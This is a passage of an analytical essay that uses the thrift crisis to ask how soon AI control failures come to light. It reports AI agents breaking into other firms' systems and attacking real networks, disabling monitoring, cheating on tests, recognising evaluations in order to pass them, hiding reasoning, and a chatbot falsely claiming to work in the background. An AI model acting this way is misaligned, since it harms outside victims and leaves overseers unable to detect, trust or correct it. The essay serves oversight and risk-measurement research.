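Christiano doubted that competition alone could dispossess people quickly. He roughly estimated that if investors on average save 99% of their income, a person who saves only 95% would see their share of the world fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is strictly proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third.) But this mainly reassures people who own capital, since those who live on wages could lose their economic position much sooner.

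Accounts of gradual loss also disagree about whether people would notice it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as a risk without a "single defining event". But in the pathway the paper describes, people lose their jobs until they can't afford basic needs, and it would be very hard to overlook millions of people who can't pay for food. The claim that nothing forces recognition is therefore much stronger for a society that shares its new wealth widely than for one that doesn't.

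Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. He thinks anticipation of very powerful AI alone could set off a sudden social upheaval. One of his examples is a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail, and so make it fail even if the belief was unfounded.

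If Jedlička is right, fear could force a confrontation over AI even when measurements detect no problem. Fear would be an unreliable substitute for recognition, since people can panic about a sound system or stay calm about a faulty one. Depositors can start a run because the bank owes them money, and workers and voters can resist AI as long as companies and governments still need them. If that need fades, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, opposition would have to come early, when the evidence for it was weakest.

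### Why a model is harder to audit than a loan

The deepest difference between the two cases is that an AI model may respond to being audited, whereas a loan does not. This can happen through evaluation awareness, or because the developer uses the test results in further training, which shapes the next version to pass. Training on the results requires no awareness by the model and no intent to deceive. It drives Christiano's story, where people do it in good faith every time they correct a fault.

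Some thrift managers deceived their examiners. A manager who knew what examiners looked for could tidy the files before a visit, sell loans that had gained value while keeping those that had lost value on the books at cost, or choose next year's loans to look good under the rules. A bank therefore responds to inspection, and can change a great deal over several years, so in this respect it differs from AI only in degree.

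But an examiner who distrusted the manager could check the loans independently by having the property valued, asking for the borrower's accounts, or working out the price of a fixed-rate loan from market rates. The manager's lies, however convincing, also could not make the borrowers repay.

At most, a banker could delay discovery of the loss by lending a struggling borrower the money for the next payment. Suppose a borrower owes $100 at 10% interest and can pay nothing. If the bank lends him the interest every year for five years, its books show every payment made on time, but he ends up owing $161. He is no better able to pay than before, and the deception has made the eventual loss larger.

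An examiner of an AI model often has to question the system whose disposition is in doubt, and its answers are much of the evidence. If the model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, there is no equivalent of a bank borrower's missed payments to expose the problem. Its behaviour in real use may eventually do so, but only if the situation that triggers the fault arises and somebody can recognise what happened.

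A model is easier to inspect than this view implies. Between rounds of training it is a fixed file of numbers, which its developer can copy, examine from the inside and run thousands of times on the same question, while a bank examiner can do none of this to a borrower. Christiano has also described a more hopeful arrangement, in which people take a random sample of an AI's decisions and evaluate them closely with the help of other AIs. If the evaluation is good enough, any action the system knows people would dislike on reflection can be expected to score badly. Random sampling makes it harder for the system to behave well only when someone is looking, but it doesn't help with decisions the evaluators can't understand.

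A developer can also keep some tests out of training, so that the model never learns to pass them. This protection is only partial, because if the developer discards every model that fails such a test and trains another until one passes, the developer is again selecting for models that pass the test, whether or not they are safe.

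## The view that AI control failures come to light sooner than bank losses did

People find out what a model will do by using it as well as from its developer's tests, because its misbehaviour in use affects somebody. In September 2026, after several months of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that "rogue" agents had become public knowledge while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Even fairly small harms had provoked a fierce reaction. They see this as support for their continuity hypothesis, roughly that dangerous abilities arrive gradually enough to give warning. They had set out their wider position a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

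If they are right, bank history is too pessimistic a guide to how quickly AI control failures come to light. They were not writing about thrifts, so this reply to the bank model is reconstructed from their arguments.

### Outsiders who feel the effects

While an insolvent thrift stayed open, its borrowers made their payments, its savers got their interest, and nobody outside felt the hidden loss. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions, by contrast, often does so on somebody else's computer, whose owner has good reason to investigate and no reason to protect the developer. Discovery is also more likely when an agent affects many people. If each of 300 victims has only a 1% chance of noticing an intrusion and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

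But a victim may notice the damage without knowing its cause. Hugging Face went to the FBI after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face did not know who or what had attacked it, and OpenAI explained later. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects agent activity that researchers and volunteers have spotted on the public internet. In a milder case, a volunteer in October 2026 described what may have been agents searching five archives of old newspapers, and had to list the model and its operator as unknown.

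The 95% figure assumes that the victims' chances are independent. If an agent's break-in looks just like a human hacker's, all 300 victims may report one. Outsiders can therefore start an investigation early but may need the developer's help to finish it.

Once the cause is public, officials can move much faster than they did with the thrifts. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, little more than three months after OpenAI's announcement. They also warn that talk of "rogue" agents may lead investigators to study the model's behaviour and overlook the managers' decisions, which would help the company defend itself.

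Outside victims can reveal incidents, but not a disposition that a model has never had the chance to act on, because it has not yet harmed anyone. Some incidents also have no outside witnesses, such as when an agent switches off a monitor inside its developer's own systems.

### Logs that someone can search later

An AI agent works by producing text and commands, which its developer can store. If nobody notices a problem at the time, someone may still find it months later with better tools.

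METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

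That condition matters because keeping a log is much easier than reading it. *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a security company's blog post by Simonnet, reports that neither Anthropic nor Meta detected its own agents' break-ins. A later review of 141,000 evaluation runs and a notice from a testing partner brought them to light. An unread log makes a failure detectable, but it doesn't make insiders aware of it. Similarly, the thrift supervisors already had reports in their files that showed the insolvencies.

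A catalogue also has a selection effect, since it can include only the incidents that somebody caught. METR could not have listed an incident if the agent had erased all traces of it, and it says that it cannot rule out much more severe cases. Rein (2026) agrees in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but warns that logs help only if the agent cannot tamper with them. Agents can already interfere with monitoring, as Rao (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*.

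The tools for reading logs are at least improving. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to search stored ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then to determine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, and the user waited for hours before it admitted that it couldn't. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults.

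Sheahan also tested three generations of OpenAI's models as judges. The newer ones found more of the real faults with fewer false alarms, and the oldest, released about a year before, did not seem capable enough. So a developer that keeps its logs might find a fault next year in one that looks clean today. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

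Looking for unhappy users also misses many faults. Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. If these made up 10% of all conversations and were twice as likely as the rest to contain a fault, they would account for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of the faulty conversations. The other 82% would be conversations in which the mood did not worsen.

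Logs mostly reveal incidents, because they contain nothing about situations that have never arisen. A slow change in a model's behaviour is a partial exception, since someone could find it by comparing old logs with new ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists one such change, a gradual loss of alignment over successive deployments, as a warning sign. But it also lists models that alter their behaviour to evade evaluation, and the logs of such a model could make its behaviour look better than it is.

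### Customers without a guarantee

Deposit insurance gave savers a reason to stay calm, and no government offers AI customers anything similar. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the developer. It therefore has a reason to complain, warn others and buy from someone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to play a large part in keeping AI under control, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. Their main example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and led the market. Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which had been more aggressive than Waymo, was about to shut down. They believe that safety caused these differences in success. But Cruise fell behind partly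 because it lost its licence, so some of the pressure came from regulators.

Customers react to failures that hurt them, but a control failure may hurt someone else. If an agent does a customer's job by breaking into another firm's database, the customer may see only good work delivered early. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that consumers find it hard to assess a product's safety, and that companies cut corners when others bear the harm. They contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and where market pressure has not been enough. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. Customers will probably expose failures much sooner in the uses that resemble cars.

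Customers could in principle react to a hidden disposition in a model, as depositors react to suspected insolvency in a bank run. But they have no reason to suspect a model that has always served them well. They can spread the news of a hidden disposition and make it expensive for the developer only after someone else has found it.

### People who gain by exposing a failure

Rivals can win customers by exposing a competitor's control failure, and researchers can build a reputation by doing so. Employees may want to clear their consciences, as some who have spoken out apparently did. In September 2026 the president of METR, an independent evaluator, told a US Senate subcommittee about the incidents, in testimony published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Outside researchers are also among those reviewing the tens of thousands of episodes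 that Parekh describes.

Testing by outside researchers is the route to early discovery best suited to a fault that exists before anything triggers it. Researchers can imitate the triggering situation and see what the model does, without waiting for that situation to arise in use. Employees can do the same and can also see the developer's internal results. These experiments are weaker when a model can tell that it is being tested, but many independent groups using different methods are more likely to find a convincing test than one company is.

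All this depends on how much access outside researchers have to the models. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan predicted a huge amount of outside safety research as long as companies let outsiders use their models through an API, which connects a model to other people's programs. With an API, researchers can send a model prompts and study its outputs, but they can't examine its internal workings. The *Normal Technology* essay itself warns that when only a few companies can build the most advanced models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

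Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised a more serious difficulty. She feared that companies would use their best systems mainly internally, to speed up AI research, and sell only enough products to keep investors interested. The outside world would then see little until the systems were very powerful. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of what AI systems need to learn can come only from real use. But he said evidence of companies rapidly handing broad decisions to AI would substantially change his views. Both wanted companies to disclose more about their internal use of AI, which would show which of them was right.

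Rivals may also be less eager to publicise each other's failures than they seem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models and asks whether the leading developers have crossed the same capability threshold. If they have, a company that publicises a competitor's failure invites questions about its own models.

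Officials or the developer's managers must also accept what outsiders find. Japan's government resisted accepting private analysts' judgment that its banks were insolvent.

### Small failures before large ones

Early discovery helps most if the first failures are small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they will be, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and cautiously. An AI system must prove reliable at less important work long before anyone gives it control of something important. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it could do worse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider systems that only pretend to behave well an important engineering problem, which developers can work on before and during use.

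Developers also argue for learning from real use. Sheahan argues that laboratory tests have limits, and that some faults appear only when a model handles the full variety of real requests. One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the wording could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The macro deleted whole rows, and the user lost everything. The mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint.

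Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from such faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a laboratory test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of producing it. If all customers together would give the model 100 million tasks a day, a release to 1% of them will produce the fault about ten times a day, and a full release about 1,000 times. If the developer takes a week to notice, the fault will have occurred about 70 times with the small release and 7,000 times with the full one. Thrifts had no such option, because a rise in interest rates reduced the value of all their old mortgages at once.

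This works for faults that occur at random, but much less well for faults that depend on opportunity. A model that misbehaves only when it controls something valuable will pass through every early stage without trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The fault came to light only after hospitals had begun using the tool on patients.

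Adoption may not be slow either. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This is a problem for the normal-technology view, which relies on extra caution in such settings.

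In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as a society's capacity to deal with harm. They would strengthen it with early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so they evidently do not expect failures to come to light without help.

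Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This is a large concession because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so no cautious customer had a chance to try them on minor work first. The incident supports the argument about outside victims much better than the argument about slow adoption.

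Narayanan told Cotra that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be too little of the right kinds of measurement. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind what AI systems can do.

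## Whether the hidden loss can be measured

Narayanan told Cotra that a missed early warning usually means too little measurement. By that reasoning, the thrifts' insolvency should have been easy to detect, because they reported regularly to their supervisors in dollars and the interest rates that had ruined them were public. Many insolvent thrifts looked sound only because the supervisors had chosen a lenient way to measure capital, and economists who distrusted it could calculate a stricter figure from the same reports. A similar calculation for an AI developer requires three things that the economists could mostly take for granted: a common unit, access to the evidence, and an object that doesn't change while it is being measured.

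### What outsiders could work out about a thrift

A thrift's capital depends on what counts as an asset. A thrift with $95 of deposits, $90 of home loans at book value and $4 of goodwill is $1 short under ordinary accounting, which includes the goodwill. Thomson reports that from November 1981 a weak thrift could give FSLIC a "net-worth certificate" in exchange for a promissory note, and that the regulator accepted the certificate as capital. Under these more generous supervisory rules, a $3 exchange would turn the $1 shortfall into $2 of capital.

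Tangible net worth is stricter than ordinary accounting because it leaves out goodwill, and on that measure the thrift is $5 short. If its loans are the 30-year, 6% loans of the earlier example and market rates are 12%, it is about $42 short at market value. The choice of measure made a large difference to the number of real thrifts that looked insolvent in late 1988:

| Measure | The example thrift's capital | Insolvent thrifts still open, late 1988 |
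|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' rules | +$2 | 222 |
| Ordinary accounting | −$1 | 339 |
| Tangible net worth | −$5 | at least 408 |
| Estimated market value | −$42 | 705 |

The first three counts come from *3rd Quarter Summary Sheet Data on Financial Troubled S&Ls*, a table in the FDIC's archive. They leave out 208 thrifts that FSLIC dealt with that year. The tangible count is a minimum because it omits profitable thrifts that failed only the tangible test. The last count is Kane and Yu's for the end of the year. Fewer than a third as many thrifts were insolvent under the supervisors' rules as were insolvent at market value.

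The thrifts counted as insolvent under a stricter measure could also be larger. Brumbaugh (1987), in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, lists 453 thrifts with $95.5 billion of assets that failed or were insolvent in 1982. The FDIC counts 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets that were open at the end of that year and had negative tangible net worth.

Most of the supervisors' changes made it easier for thrifts to meet their capital requirements. As Thomson describes, they lowered the capital a thrift needed from 5% of its assets to 3%, and from November 1982 they let it count "appraised equity capital". This meant a thrift could record a gain on its own buildings without selling them, but still did not have to record the loss on its mortgages.

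An outsider could estimate that loss by taking the size and remaining length of the loans from the thrift's reports and discounting the payments as in the earlier example. This involves some guesswork, but the estimate can still show a large shortfall even when the guesses are far off. In the original example, the thrift's shortfall was $36.50. If the outsider had misjudged the market rate by one percentage point, he would have estimated the shortfall at about $32 or $41. If he had assumed that every borrower would repay after twelve years instead of thirty, he would have valued the loans at $65 and still found the thrift $30 short.

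By 1982 he needed only a rough estimate. The FDIC reports that the industry's tangible net worth had fallen from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5%. A 30-year loan at 6% loses 0.5% of its value if market rates rise by about 0.05 percentage points. The rate on three-month Treasury bills, which influences the interest savers demand, had risen by almost ten percentage points between January 1980 and May 1981.

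Kane made one such outside estimate, that FSLIC's shortfall had reached $100 billion by 1982. Thomson traces it to a book Kane published in 1985, two years before Congress acknowledged any of the problem. Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the thrifts' regulator, endorsed the figure before Congress in 1990. So a good measurement was available long before officials acted on it.

The losses were harder for outsiders to measure once they came from bad loans instead of interest rates. According to Thomson, poor assets, especially property in the Southwest, accounted for virtually all of the remaining problem by 1987. Bond prices can't be used to value a half-empty office block in Texas, so somebody has to inspect it. FSLIC could do so, but Thomson cites a finding that it still underestimated the cost of closures by an average of 26% between 1984 and 1987. At that rate, a closure it expected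 to cost $74 million would have cost $100 million.

FSLIC's forecasts and the bills it later paid were both in dollars, and this common unit let researchers calculate how wrong the forecasts had been. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI developer's estimate of its own risk.

### What an AI developer publishes instead

An AI developer's closest equivalent to published accounts is its risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one for internal use known only as Model 2. The section on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

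The August rating of "low" was higher than Anthropic's previous ratings. In February it had called the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and around April it assessed the risk as "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a different explanation, that Anthropic's claims still implied a very low risk but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both explanations can be true if the incidents made Anthropic trust its own argument less. However, a reader cannot tell from a one-word change whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

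The argument behind the rating is structured somewhat like a balance sheet. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many kinds of input, and unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular contexts. For each part, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which must be true but is useful only if someone can measure the terms. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of a thousand. By comparison, the outsider who misjudged the thrift's interest rate by a whole point was wrong by about an eighth.

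Many of the terms also depend on the assumption that the models are not good at secretly undermining the people who oversee them. Anthropic bases this assumption on tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding what they were doing. It accepts that several of its other claims would fail if the assumption were wrong, and the first limitation it lists is that the models may be better at concealment than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the assumption is probably true for now, but he points out that much of the evidence comes from tests, which a model good at concealment might deliberately do badly on.

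Anthropic's definition of misalignment is similarly hard to apply. Under this definition, a computation inside the model is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. The computation need not be observable, so the definition sensibly covers dispositions that never show in the model's behavior. But Anthropic adds that fully understanding a computation might require tools that do not yet exist, whereas the definition of market value specified a price that economists could look up.

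The report is still much better than nothing, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, found it moderately reassuring. Anthropic volunteered several embarrassing facts, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Thrift managers seldom volunteered such facts. But these disclosures cover only problems that Anthropic has found and chosen to publish.

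### What outside reviewers have been able to see

METR, the evaluator that compiled the catalogue of 44 incidents, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026. It usually accepted the risk rating but criticised the argument for it. For example, METR agreed with the February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk from misalignment was very low, but it had noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. There is no such evidence for Model 2, because the public never used it.

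A second review concerned the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The error was small, but METR also objected to the survey's small size.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were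 one.

This is less reassuring than the shared word "low" suggests. If a supervisor said that a thrift was too small to do much damage, depositors still wouldn't know whether it was solvent, and the reassurance would disappear as the thrift grew. Developers are trying to make their models more capable as fast as they can, so a rating that depends on limited ability may no longer hold for the next model.

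The agreement was also not an independent measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They were like an auditor who has seen the full accounts but not the loan files. However, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

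By November METR had much better access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but readers could not check how it had reached them. In contrast, Benston and Carhill could dispute Kane and Yu's conclusion using the same filings.

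Access did not settle everything for METR either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for them. A thrift with capital of 2.9% was below the 3% line, and the only argument was over how to measure capital, whereas here people who had seen the private evidence could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also just reworded the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new version harder to follow but acceptable, and worries more generally about companies that revise their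 thresholds as they approach them.

### METR's survey of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to examine several AI companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

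METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to remove within months.

The companies had a good deal of influence over the report, though they could not veto it. Each could redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw partway through without anyone announcing it, so readers cannot know whether others took part and left. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its findings, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These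 terms were probably reasonable for a pilot that depended on the companies' goodwill, but they would be strange for a bank examination.

The total of 44 incidents is also less like a ledger entry than it looks. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating, but it listed only the 18 incidents it found most interesting after a quick look. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Nobody can turn the total into a rate, because METR did not know how many tasks the agents in the public documents had completed. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the incidents by severity, and the same model had misbehaved in seven of them.

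URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a digest of METR's findings, highlights that METR also deliberately excluded cases in which AI undermines human control indirectly. Some of the main measurements listed in the digest are that cheating was involved in 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks and that monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. Both figures are useful, but they cannot be added together. A bank can offset a $3 loss on one loan against a $5 gain on another, but no one knows how many points on a monitoring test would make up for a given amount of cheating.

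### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness matters a great deal to a risk report that relies on tests. An artificial scenario may be too tidy or offer an unusually convenient chance to misbehave, and either could reveal that it is a test.

Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly weakens its tests, but acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR named this as its main disagreement with the February assessment. Mowshowitz adds that the problem is worst in the most important case, a dangerously misaligned model, because such a model has the most to gain from recognising a test.

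An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous disposition, and that a test catches 90% of those models and never flags a safe one. A clean result then lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that most of the dangerous models recognise the test, so that it catches only 20% of them. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 8%. The developer sees the same clean result in both cases and doesn't know which one applies.

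A model can also treat real life as a test. Anthropic's analysis of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents describes a model that attacked real systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. The environment contained clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and Anthropic thought the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the situation plainer, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. So even when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, that is unreliable evidence of what it has worked out.

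Written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence reviewers have. METR asked the four developers for it, and Anthropic relies on it when arguing that its models are bad at concealment. But it is useful only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. If a developer scores the reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and do the objectionable part without writing it down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of scoring quite a lot. METR had already recommended in February that Anthropic look more deeply for disguised misaligned reasoning.

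Anthropic asked Claude to review the risk assessment and published the result. Mowshowitz notes Claude's concern that training might have fitted the models to the tests. The criticism was fair, but it came from the kind of system whose honesty was in question, so a reader who doubts Claude's test results has equal reason to doubt its review.

### Mehta's bank-style scores

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to supply the missing numbers by borrowing from Basel III, the international banking rules that regulators agreed after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Under Basel III, a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta proposes that AI developers likewise accept stricter controls on riskier systems, beginning with those they use internally. Three scores would determine how strict the controls are for each system.

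The first score, which he calls effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, from 0 for none to 1 for the most widely deployed model.

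His example is an imaginary research agent, Model X, which about 400 people use inside a company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has broad access to tools but cannot release code by itself, so Mehta sets A at 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. It is an internal system, but it can write to the software that tests and delivers the company's code, so he sets R at 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate is

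3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The regulator, however, would use the top of each range:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The top of the range puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, although the central estimate would not. Using the top of the range discourages companies from being vague. Thrift supervisors did roughly the opposite when they left doubtful assets at book value.

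Red-team hours measure how hard people have tried to make the model misbehave. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by one weight for its independence and another for its access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
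| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X needs more testing. Its alignment robustness score, which measures how consistently it behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It refuses bad requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks. The company would therefore have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the code system until an independent audit, and delay giving it to more users.

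These are reasonable precautions for such a model, and someone might well recommend them without calculating anything. The scores add a rule that a company can't easily negotiate away. But the result depends heavily on numbers that Mehta describes as illustrative. Changing one debatable weight, the independence weight for the company's own testers, from 0.3 to 0.65 would bring the total to 1,008 hours, and Model X would pass. By contrast, the thrift calculation could absorb a large error in the interest rate because the rate was observable and the shortfall was enormous.

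Mehta's explanation of why Model X is in the top tier also doesn't quite fit his numbers. He attributes it to the company's vagueness about the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy (A). But if the company disclosed everything about the tools and A were exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the top-tier threshold. If instead reach (R) were known to be 0.15, the upper estimate would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The company would therefore gain more by explaining where the model's code goes than by describing its tools.

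A more basic difficulty is that the unit can change size. Autonomy is measured relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so if a rival built one twice as autonomous, A for Model X would halve. Model X's upper estimate would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta considers this moving reference point appropriate for a system for monitoring the whole industry. It may be useful for ranking models at a given moment, but it makes the scores a poor record of whether the danger is growing.

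None of the three scores directly measures a hidden disposition. Compute at risk would be the same for a trustworthy model and a treacherous one with equal training, autonomy and reach. Only the robustness score concerns behaviour, and it rises with consistency, so a model that recognised every test and behaved perfectly in all of them would score 1.

### What the weights could rest on

Banks can estimate risk weights from recorded defaults. If 150 of 10,000 similar loans default in a year, the default rate is 1.5%, and the error due to chance is probably no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The bank can also measure how much it recovered from those borrowers. Economic conditions may change and banks may choose convenient assumptions, but the estimate can be checked against the next year's defaults.

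AI developers have no such record for the outcomes they most want to prevent. Even if the true risk of catastrophe were 14% per model each year, there would be about a 5% chance that 20 advanced models would each work for a year without one. Developers cannot wait for enough catastrophes to improve the estimate.

Smaller incidents could serve as a substitute if developers also recorded how much work their models did without incident. They could then calculate an incident rate for each kind of task and level of access. This rate might not predict a catastrophe, because an agent that cuts corners to finish its task may be quite different from one that is waiting for an opportunity. A falling rate could also mean that the agents had become harder to catch.

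Researchers could calibrate the weights for testing by planting faults in models and timing how long testers take to find them. If testers with full access to a model needed 40 hours on average to find a fault, and testers who could only send it questions needed 200, an hour of restricted testing would get a weight of 0.2, the same as Mehta's placeholder. Anthropic already draws on its experience of deliberately training misaligned models. The method's weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

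If a formula determines how strict the controls are, companies will be tempted to improve their score without reducing the risk. Mehta considers this the most important way his scheme could fail, and cites banks that chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. The Basel rules responded by setting a floor at 72.5% of the standard method's result. If the standard method gives $100 of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives $60, the bank must use $72.50. Mehta proposes similar standard tables for autonomy and reach, with outside audits. But the Basel floor works because the standard method gives regulators a second estimate based on experience, whereas Mehta's tables would be based on guesses and would at best make every company use the same ones.

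Mehta anticipates much of this. He accepts that AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market price that continuously reflects a developer's risk, and that scores of this kind could create false assurance. He therefore treats the scores as instruments to test in pilot exercises. That seems right, as long as nobody uses them to justify relaxing a safeguard in the meantime.
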